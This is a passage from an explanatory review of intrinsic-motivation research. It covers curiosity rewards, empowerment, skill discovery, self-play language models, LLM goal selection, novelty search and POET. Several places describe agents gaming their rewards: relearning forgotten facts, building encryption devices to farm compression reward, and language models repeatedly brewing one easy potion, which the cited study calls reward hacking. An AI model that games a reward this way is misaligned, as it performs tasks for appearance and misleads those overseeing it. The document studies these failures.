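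| Information gain about the rules | Nothing | Probabilities for all possible worlds, usually only approximated |
| Learning progress | Nothing | The predictor and an estimate of its earlier error |
| Compression progress | Nothing | Old and new compressors, both run on the whole history |

A reward for compression progress also arrives late. The agent may take thousands of other actions before it has found and tested a better compressor, and it then has to work out which of its actions led to the reward.

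### A predictor that learns by reading

Much of the computation needed to measure learning progress goes into retraining the predictor during exploration. Large sequence models, such as language models, can learn with their weights frozen. Their predictions change as they read more of a history, which researchers call in-context learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether such a model could supply a curiosity reward.

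They first trained a model on many randomly generated worlds of one kind. Then they froze it and trained an agent to explore new worlds of that kind. To measure how much an observation had taught, they compared the model's later predictions with and without that observation in its context:

reward = sum over later steps of [ ln p(observation | full history) − ln p(observation | history with this step hidden) ]

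Because the reward depends on later observations, the agent gains nothing from merely fitting the digit it has just seen.

They proved that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every world where each state depends on the one before and partly on chance. The hidden-step reward fails because seeing where a ball is helps anyone predict where it will be a moment later, even someone who already knows the laws of motion perfectly. The agent is therefore rewarded for learning when it has found out nothing new about how the world works, and a longer history doesn't remove the error.

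The problem disappears if the trials are separate, as when a scientist starts each experiment afresh. In that setting the reward is never higher on average than the true information gain, and approaches it as the series of trials gets longer. Elmoznino and colleagues also showed exactly what is wrong with surprise:

average surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

The entropy is the part nobody can predict. The sum is 0 + 2.3 for the single-digit screen and 2.3 + 0 for the first look at the number on the wall.

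They tested this in three settings, where an agent measured an unknown function with noisy patches laid out like a checkerboard, guessed secret colour codes in the game Mastermind, or worked out how potions changed stones. In the noisy version of Mastermind, one colour scrambled the feedback whenever the agent guessed it. Rewarding surprise worked well in the Mastermind and potion games when there was no noise. With noise, it did worse than random exploration in all three settings, while the hidden-step reward still worked well.

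These worlds are small and simple, and the theory assumes a nearly perfect predictor. Large language models often give badly calibrated probabilities, and a model trained on random actions may predict poorly once a curious agent starts choosing unusual ones. The agent also gets its reward only at the end of an episode. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists what computational curiosity has traditionally needed: a predictor that can learn, updates to it from the current interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen to increase that reward. A frozen model updates only by adding to its context, which seems good enough until the context is full.

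### Boredom, forgetting and useless detail

Once an agent can predict everything around it, its curiosity reward falls to zero and gives it no reason to choose one action over another. This is fine if there is nothing left to learn, but the reward can disappear too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that in random network distillation, the network trained to copy a random network can match it so well that the reward vanishes. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) adds that the bonuses are uneven even before the agent has explored anything.

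Rescaling the rewards so that they never fade can hide the problem. Suppose the agent's latest attempts took it 10, 12 and 14 metres beyond familiar ground, and later attempts take it only 10, 12 and 14 centimetres beyond it. If the engineers divide each batch of rewards by its own average, both batches look the same, and the agent seems to be exploring as much as ever. Belikov warns about this batch-by-batch scaling.

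An agent that forgets can be rewarded repeatedly for learning the same thing. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new data. In the corridor, the agent's surprise at the 7 on the wall fell from 2.3 to 0.09 nats over 100 visits, so it earned about 2.2 nats of learning progress. If it then trains on other rooms until it has forgotten the 7, it can come back and earn the 2.2 nats again. An agent with a bad memory could alternate between two rooms forever, collecting reward without any lasting gain in knowledge. Schmidhuber's rule of testing each compressor on the whole history protects against this if the reward can be negative, because the agent then loses as much reward by forgetting as it gains by relearning. A measure that uses the absolute change in error rewards forgetting as well as learning.

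An agent can also learn details that it has no use for. In one experiment, Blad and colleagues gave each image a permanent label chosen at random from a small set, so a picture of a cat might always be labelled a dog. The labels followed no pattern, but a network could make progress by memorising them. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a model learns may never help with any task. An agent that memorised a phone book of 1,000 seven-digit numbers would make about 16,000 nats of learning progress.

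An agent rewarded for compression progress gains nothing from reading a phone book once, because a program that can reproduce the book has to contain it. Storing the book saves space only when the agent reads it again. A questioner at a 2009 talk by Schmidhuber raised another weakness. An AI could build a device that encrypts a long row of ones, displays the result and then reveals the key. A million bits that looked random would suddenly compress to a few hundred, and the AI would collect a very large reward for learning only what was inside its own device.

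Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy" and thinks that changes to the agent alone probably can't solve it. An agent rewarded for control over its surroundings can also have this problem, since it can flip the same switch forever. Belikov proposes changing the environment instead. In a planned test environment, every action uses energy, and an agent that runs low moves more weakly and erratically. Food restores its energy but brings no reward. An agent rewarded for control would then have a reason to leave its toy and eat.

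This is so far only a plan, and it may not suit every kind of curiosity. If hunger makes an agent move erratically, the results of its actions become harder to predict, so an agent that seeks surprise might prefer to stay hungry. Belikov also expects that an agent will eventually exhaust or exploit any fixed intrinsic reward. He suggests that the challenges must keep growing, perhaps through competing agents or through objectives that change as old behaviours become common.

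## What does an agent learn from goals it sets itself?

An agent rewarded for control can keep flipping one switch indefinitely, even though the switch has only two settings. Someone in a well-stocked workshop could produce thousands of different results. A designer might therefore reward an agent for having many results within reach, or make it practise producing them one after another. This practice requires a supply of goals, and how much the agent has to learn depends on how varied they are.

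### Keeping options open

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. Each of these leaves a person able to do more, whatever they later want to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, add examples from other species, such as sugar around a bacterium and a chimpanzee's rank in its group. They had introduced a measure of this in 2005 and named it empowerment:

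empowerment of a situation = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S′ is its sensor readings afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can reliably carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors.

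If every action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Squares within 1 step | Empowerment | Squares within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
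| Beside a wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner. If the floor is so slippery that the agent ends up on a random one of the five squares whatever it tries, it can still reach all five, but its empowerment is zero because its final position carries no information about its choice. For the same reason, a screen that shows random digits whatever the agent does adds nothing to its empowerment. A keypad that lets it choose the digit adds log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

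Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. They told the program only to seek empowerment, not to keep the pole up, and it balanced the pole anyway. This is presumably because an upright pole can still go either way, while a fallen one leaves the program little to control.

Apart from the safety worry about machines that seek influence for its own sake, empowerment has several limits as a remedy for narrow learning. Salge and colleagues say it isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent that already has plenty of options can stay where it is and learn nothing new. It also has to know what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment, so the measure is more a way of using knowledge than of getting it. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps, since five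 actions give 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the exact quantity "notoriously expensive to compute", so researchers usually approximate it.

People also have to choose how many steps to look ahead and which sensors count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice of sensors in the formula, as a sensor that selects the parts of the future the agent should control. If the sensor reports only the shape of a drawing, the agent has no more reason to learn about colour than the network that had to name shapes had.

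Researchers have also used empowerment to assess agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version of it as a stand-in for capability, on the reasoning that if rewards were spread evenly over the possible outcomes, an agent with more control over events would collect more reward.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Empowerment ranks situations, but it doesn't teach an agent to do anything in them. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used a similar quantity to teach an agent many behaviours, which they call skills. A skill is a policy with a number, and the training repeats four steps:

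1. Draw a skill number z at random and keep it for the whole attempt.
2. Let the agent act, with z as an extra input to its policy.
3. After each step, have a second network, the discriminator, guess z from the state the agent is in.
4. Reward the agent if the discriminator gives the right number a high probability, and train the discriminator to guess better.

The reward comes from the mutual information between skills and states. If Z is the skill and S the state,

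I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = average of [ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ]

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first term is as large as it can be if every skill is equally likely. The second is small if the state gives the skill away. Nobody can compute p(z | s) exactly, because that would mean adding up every skill's behaviour in every state, so the method uses the discriminator's estimate q(z | s) instead. An estimate can't do better on average than the true probabilities, which means that

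I(S; Z) ≥ average of [ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ]

and raising the right-hand side raises a floor under the mutual information. The quantity in brackets becomes the reward:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With four skills, p(z) is 1/4. At the starting point, where every skill looks the same, the discriminator can do no better than assign each skill a probability of 1/4, so the reward is zero. If the agent reaches a place where the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 1/2, the reward is log₂ (1/2) − log₂ (1/4) = 1 bit. If that probability is 1, the reward is 2 bits. Both the agent and the discriminator do better when the skills are easy to tell apart.

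The method also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can within each skill. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits soon becomes hard to recognise, so the randomness pushes skills apart. The discriminator uses states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect, such as changing how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. The method keeps all skills equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to use each skill and was soon using only a handful, because the most distinctive skills got most of the practice.

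On an empty grid, the best solution without the bonus for randomness provably divides the squares evenly among the skills. With the bonus, territories with short borders score higher, so two skills in a flat with two rooms would probably each cover one room, with the border at the door.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tried their method on simulated bodies without rewarding any particular movement. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not in a straight line. They also picked the skill that best suited a standard task and trained it further on that task. This was faster than training a new network, not counting the training needed to learn the skills.

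Falling over counts as a good skill by this measure because it is easy to recognise. Once the discriminator is certain, no further achievement raises that part of the reward. In an imitation test, the researchers gave the system four expert movements and had it choose its closest skill for each, but it couldn't match a handstand. Limiting the discriminator's input to the ant's centre of mass made the skills more useful for walking between set points, but the researchers chose that limit knowing what the later task would be.

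### Practising every outcome

In goal-conditioned learning, the extra input to the policy describes the state the agent should reach, whereas a skill number doesn't describe anything. In the simplest version, the agent gets a reward for reaching that state. It can practise a different goal on every attempt, choosing among states it has seen or predicts are possible. If the agent with two buttons and eight drawings has to produce each drawing in turn, it can no longer ignore colour, because half of the drawings are blue.

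Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*, argues broadly for training agents on goals they set themselves. He reasons that AI systems are useful because someone or something uses their output to decide what to do, so a general objective should reward learning whatever helps to affect the world. Existing self-supervised objectives depend on people's insight into each kind of data, and he argues that an agent that tries to bring about every outcome it can would need less of that insight. He imagines a robot that does what its user asks and, in its "spare time", thinks of other outcomes and practises producing them.

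Levine expects practice at reaching self-set goals to teach an agent causes as well as patterns. A network that only predicts could learn that open umbrellas and rain go together, but an agent that tries to make it rain by opening umbrellas will find out that they don't cause it. He also connects the ability to bring about any outcome with having something close to a world model, as the theorems about agents with many goals do. He says that training a world model directly might work too, but that the usual objective for a world model has little to do with achieving anything, whereas practice at reaching goals trains the ability people eventually want.

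A delivery robot can't stop in traffic to experiment, so Levine combines self-set goals with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored experience. A recording of a robot fetching a cup can also teach an agent to open cupboards, even if that wasn't the assigned task. The hard part is that the agent has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, which no recording shows.

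Levine's paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and he lists several problems with the approach. Goal-conditioned methods can be unstable. More fundamentally, he concedes that an agent could learn to reach every possible state and still be unable to maximise every reward, because some rewards don't correspond to a single goal state. For example, a robot may have to get to the kitchen without stepping on a wet floor. Being in the kitchen is a state, but the reward also depends on the route, and a robot that has learned to reach the kitchen as fast as possible will cross the wet floor if it is on the way. A robot that has to patrol two rooms has no final state to reach. Levine thinks an agent trained to reach goals may still have learned things that help it pick up such tasks quickly, and he suggests looking to skill discovery for a more general objective.

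### How much can a set of skills cover?

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows what methods based on mutual information can and can't prepare an agent for. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with earlier visits counting for more. With three states, the three shares add up to one, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The policies possible in an environment fill a flat-sided shape inside that triangle, and for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy is at a corner. A complete set of skills would include one for every corner.

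The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is 2⁸ = 256 for eight drawings and two buttons. Yet a method that maximises mutual information finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, here eight, because maximising it leaves every skill at the same distance from the average of all the skills. The average has seven free numbers and the common distance is an eighth. Each new skill fixes one of them, so a ninth would fit only by coincidence. Training with a hundred skill numbers doesn't help, since the extra ones only copy existing skills. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, the limit is 100 skills, while the number of corners could be as high as 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰.

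Each of these skills is the best policy for some reward. But an agent that simply uses its best skill on a new task will often do badly, and the paper shows that adding actions to the objective doesn't fix this.

The positive result is that maximising mutual information gives the agent a useful place to start learning. It puts the average of the skills as close as possible to the policy furthest from it. If somebody then picks the worst possible reward for the agent, no other starting point guarantees a better result, counting both the reward the agent misses and how far it has to move.

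This guarantee assumes that the agent adapts in one exact step, by directly changing the share of time it spends in each state. A real agent can only adjust its network's weights, and it has to explore to find out how each adjustment changes where it spends its time. The paper calls its model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". So the theorem is a reason to use such skills as a starting point, but it doesn't show how much they would help a real robot.

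### Language models that write their own exercises

A robot's goals can be states of its surroundings, while a language model can write its goals down as problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list of numbers and then drop the last one, so that the input 3, 5, 8 gives the output 8, 5.

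- In deduction, the model gets the program and the input 3, 5, 8 and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output 8, 5 and has to find an input that produces it. Many answers are right, including 1, 5, 8.
- In induction, it gets some examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Other examples, which it hasn't seen, test the result.

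Python runs the code and checks every answer, so the model never judges its own answers. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice.

The model gets a reward for each correct solution. As the inventor of problems, it gets a reward that depends on s, the share of attempts in which it solves the problem:

reward for proposing = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

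If the model makes eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that it solves once, 0.5 for one that it solves four times, and zero for one that it always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the model almost always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward is also only a stand-in for learning. If a program does a very long calculation and reports whether the last digit is even, the model might never learn to do better than guess. Its success rate s would then stay near one half, and the reward would stay at about 0.5. This is a version of the noisy television, and the check for random programs wouldn't catch it.

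The approach still worked. The table gives average percentage scores on three programming tests and six mathematics tests that people wrote.

| Starting model | Programming, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
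| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The gains in mathematics are surprising because the model practised only on code. Similar models trained on programming questions chosen by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Averaged over both subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-made questions scored 48.6. Training on mathematics questions was still better for mathematics, with a top score of 45.8. For Llama, too, practice on human-made questions gave slightly better results than practice on self-made ones. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama version sometimes produced alarming statements in its reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment".

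The title is a little misleading. The self-play used no outside questions beyond one trivial example program, but all these models had already trained on huge amounts of human writing and code, so some of the gain may have come from drawing out abilities they already had. People also chose Python and the three kinds of problem.

Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started two networks from random weights. One writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the other learns to predict the bytes the programs produce. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second network's prediction loss on several natural data sets fell predictably as the pair used more computing power. Because the networks get no head start from human data, this is a much cleaner test of whether self-made exercises teach anything general,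 although Cowsik and Dolev call it an initial proof of concept.

Other successors differ mainly in how they reward the question-setter and check the answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero has the model write mathematics questions, rewards it when the solver is uncertain, and penalizes it for repeating itself. Agent0 adds a reward for using tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents, and DiagEvo records why the solver fails and aims new questions at those causes. Self-Questioning Language Models, mentioned in *SPADE* (2026), also uses a majority vote, which it uses to identify problems that are solved only some of the time.

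If six out of ten attempts make the same mistake, voting selects that mistake and training strengthens it. *G-Zero* (2026) removes the outside check even for open-ended requests, such as writing, where no program could mark the answer. One part of the system looks for requests that the model handles badly and writes hints, and another part trains on them, using a signal that measures how hard the request was and how informative the hint was. The paper concludes that models can improve on internal feedback alone, but a signal that comes entirely from the model can't correct something the model is confidently wrong about. Running code in Python can correct such mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer the programming version wherever it is available.

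### Which goals do models choose?

In all of these systems, a reward formula determines which problems are worth posing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines what models choose without such a formula. The study used a potion-brewing game that 175 people had played. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions, with no limit on repeats, and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Players then took a surprise test on all six recipes, with no extra payment for knowing them. Five language models later played a text version of the game 50 times each.

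People succeeded in brewing the potion they had chosen in 40% of rounds, and got 64% right in the test. They spread their choices almost evenly, roughly as if they had divided their time equally among five of the six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse in the test. They had tended to find one easy recipe and brew it repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly in both parts. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect in the test. It chose easy potions about as often as people did and went back over its recipes in cycles, though its runs varied less than people did.

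Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking". That seems a bit harsh, since nobody had told the models about the test, and a player who wants to brew potions might sensibly brew the one they know. But the repetition shows that freedom to choose goals doesn't produce broad learning by itself. An earlier study of the same people attributed their choices to learning progress, including progress that doesn't yet show in the score. Most of the models showed no sign of a similar preference.

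GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers encouraged it and Qwen3 to reason step by step, the drop between game and test shrank somewhat. Telling models to act like human participants made little difference. Claude did much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure the same. The researchers' conclusions also held when they connected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to the original interface.

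### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put each of 13 copies of an agent called Eko alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko was a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7, and it moved its body with text commands. Nobody gave it a task. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue. Every hour the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its context, but it kept its text files of notes. Its weights never changed.

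The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and laid out pictures on the ground. Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, taken from older theories of play in people and animals. The agents made up their own rules, such as a challenge to hop around a ring of cubes without touching the ground. They returned to old activities and varied them, and one drew a new figure every hour for 25 hours. They pretended, as when an agent stood as the hour hand in a clock made of cubes. They also seemed to pursue activities for their own sake. For example, one agent cancelled its own record of 50 juggling cycles after realizing that the cubes had never left its hands, then tried again under stricter rules.

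Cloos and colleagues make no claim about whether the agents enjoy any of this, and the word "play" also calls for caution. Each of the 13 agents began with a file that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so they may have been partly acting out that description. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about games and people who play them. Five more agents ran without the file and with a shorter prompt, but the tests of learning used the 13 that had it.

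In those tests, each agent got a fresh copy of the island and one hour to reach an assigned goal. The comparison group was 13 identical agents with empty notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two in the comparison group. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5. The groups differed little in how tall a single tower they could build, possibly because an hour is enough to learn that.

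The agents kept what they learned in their notes. Hitting the ground hard enough with the rock creates new cubes, and when the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, it built two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents had discovered that a cube flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the highest point.

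Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It became a better builder when the researchers deleted that note. Another never recorded how to jump onto platforms and never stood on one. A third decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the island had no air.

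The newcomers had no experience of the island, so the comparison shows that 30 hours there were useful, but not that choosing one's own goals is better than being assigned them. Testing that would require giving other agents 30 hours of assigned tasks, then comparing both groups on goals that neither had practised.

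## Can a search do better by ignoring its goal?

Agents that set their own goals still learn by trying to reach them. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who work on evolutionary algorithms, have argued that this often fails for ambitious goals because the intermediate steps usually look nothing like the goal. A search that rewards getting closer to the goal will then reject those steps.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use a Chinese finger trap to show how pursuing a goal directly can keep you from reaching it. The trap is a woven tube that holds a finger in each end. Pulling your fingers apart tightens its grip, so to get out you have to push them together, which seems to trap you more. They call a problem deceptive when the obvious measure of progress points the wrong way, and they call intermediate finds that lead to something better "stepping stones".

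In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human achievement, which they describe as a search. A painter, for example, searches all possible images for a masterpiece. Objectives may be fine for improving a golf swing, but they are less reliable for larger ambitions. Their paper *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* explains that the more ambitious the goal, the less a measure of closeness to it helps a search choose a direction.

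Their favourite example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed visitors 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and asked them to choose the ones they liked. The site then made 15 new pictures by randomly altering the chosen networks. Visitors could also start from a picture somebody else had published. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Somebody who scored pictures by how much they looked like a car would be unlikely to have kept the face.

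Stories like this are weak evidence on their own, because we pick them out after the fact and don't hear about the faces that led nowhere. Testing the argument requires comparing a search that aims at a goal with one that ignores it.

### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes the next generation by copying the best ones with random changes. Normally the score, called fitness, measures closeness to the goal. Novelty search replaces it with a measure of how different a candidate is from everything found before:

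1. Run each candidate and record a short description of its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this can simply be where it ended up.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and find the k most similar.
3. Take the average distance to those k neighbours as the novelty score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
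5. Copy the highest-scoring candidates, with random changes, and start again.

The score for a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. In the maze, the distance is the squared distance between two end points. Let k be 3, and suppose that one robot ends up 1, 2 and 2 metres from its nearest predecessors. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. Another robot ends up 5, 6 and 7 metres from its nearest predecessors, so its novelty is (25 + 36 + 49)/3, or about 37. The second robot has far more offspring, even if it finished further from the exit.

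The archive discourages the search from repeating behaviour it has already found. Lehman and Stanley also use NEAT, a method that starts with tiny neural networks and gradually adds to them, so the search tends to try simple behaviour before complicated behaviour. They describe how this could teach a two-legged robot to walk. The first robots fall over, and the search rewards any new way of falling. Once it has used up the easy ways to fall, the only way to do something new is to stay up for a while. In their experiments with a simulated walker, novelty search produced robots that walked further than those selected for walking.

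### The deceptive maze

In the main experiment, a small network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The goal-directed search scored each robot by how close it was to the exit when time ran out. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored well, while a robot on the correct route scored badly for most of the way. Another version scored robots at random. Each search could try up to 250,000 robots.

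| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robots, about a third of the 56,334 needed when rewarding closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than assigning scores at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result in an even more deceptive maze, where rewarding closeness succeeded in none of 100 runs and novelty search in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from the trend of earlier generations, succeeded in 67.

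This is good evidence that closeness to the goal can badly mislead a search, but the mazes were built to be deceptive. Closeness would work very well as a guide in a maze without dead ends, and Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search doesn't solve every problem.

### How much does it really ignore?

The bottom row of the table is the most damaging result for novelty search. With two outer walls missing, a robot can wander into empty space and end up somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Undirected search works when there are few ways to be different and being different requires some skill, and the walls of the maze ensured both.

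The choice of behaviour description matters too. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one made no significant difference, and neither did rounding the end point to a fairly coarse grid. But describing a robot only by its distance from the exit cut the success rate to 11 runs in 40, because robots in different parts of the maze then counted as the same.

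So the designer of a novelty search needs some idea of which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its end point because the task was to get somewhere. If they had described it by how often it turned left, the search might have produced thousands of novel ways of spinning on the spot. The search has no information about where the exit is, but using the end point builds in a substantial hint that location is important.

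Novelty search also has an objective. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", unlike a random walk, and it has to check whether each robot has reached the exit so that it can stop. Their argument still holds because it is only against one kind of objective, a score for closeness to a distant goal, and it allows for other kinds. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes a method called Sugar Search, which got competitive results on the same mazes without measuring novelty. New behaviour was a by-product of how the researchers set up the environment and its rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds the opposite view, that discovery needs an explicit goal.

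### Keeping the best of every kind

Pure novelty search doesn't reward improvement for its own sake. Once it has found a robot that limps, it gives little credit to one that limps better, because the behavior is hardly new. Quality-diversity algorithms address this by dividing the possible solutions into niches and keeping the best one found so far in each. Someone designing chairs this way would keep the best stool, the best armchair and the best deckchair, even if the armchair was more comfortable than the stool.

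Progress in one niche can also help another. The Innovation Engine algorithm kept one niche for each type of object that an image classifier could recognise. Whenever it altered a picture from one niche, it tested the result in all the others, so a failed attempt at one object could become the best example of another. Researchers call this goal switching. Go-Explore applied a related idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game with very rare rewards. It kept an archive of the game states it had reached, returned to them to explore further, and greatly improved on earlier results.

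*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that generates problems as well as solutions. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own walker. POET begins with flat ground. When a walker does well on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It discards copies on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Each walker then trains on its own course. POET periodically tests the walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better on it.

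Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counts as solving a course. The walkers had learned to stop at the first difficult obstacle and stand still, because falling over lost them 100 points. This is another case of the finger trap, since a walker has to risk falling to learn to jump.

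A stronger comparison trained walkers on a series of courses that got steadily closer to the target, using as much computation as POET had used to reach it. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the two harder groups. POET's own walkers had reached those targets partly by way of courses that a direct route would not have included.

This comparison is uneven because the direct methods had to solve courses that POET had already solved, while POET never had to reach a target that someone else had chosen. Wang and colleagues say that such after-the-fact comparisons are hard to avoid for a method with no target. The results show that POET can solve difficult courses, but not whether it would solve a particular course a user wanted. POET also searched a rather small space, defined by five kinds of obstacle setting that people had picked, so a new course was usually harder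 in some useful way.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

In a larger space, most new things are dull. A household robot could learn forever by arranging the cutlery in slightly different ways, since each arrangement would be new and the robot would make progress on it. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that every simple formula for interestingness fails in this way, because a search finds ways to score well without finding anything interesting. They suggest asking a language model instead, since people have written so much about what they find interesting and boring.

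One experiment used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, with 15 tasks the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 4 of them. One that chose tasks by learning progress learned 55, of which 9 were interesting. When GPT-3 also picked out the interesting tasks, so that the agent almost never practised the others, it learned 82, of which 14 were interesting. It did better on the boring tasks as well, probably because interesting tasks such as making a pickaxe also gave it practice at collecting wood.

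The researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and repetitions are easy to spot. A judge that used their list did about as well as GPT-3, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 agreed with the researchers, but not that it could recognise an interesting task nobody had thought of.

In a second version, GPT-4 proposed new tasks in a simulated kitchen and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a language model write the environments too. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly different.

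Earle and colleagues tested the taste of newer models by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI agents in place of the visitors. The agents, mostly running Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given no goal, only a short description of how the site worked. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions. To measure how varied the pictures were, the researchers placed 100 equal spheres in a space where similar pictures lie close together and calculated how large the spheres had to be to cover every picture. They did the same with one-sentence captions of the pictures.

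| Who chose | Spread of pictures | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI agents | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 |

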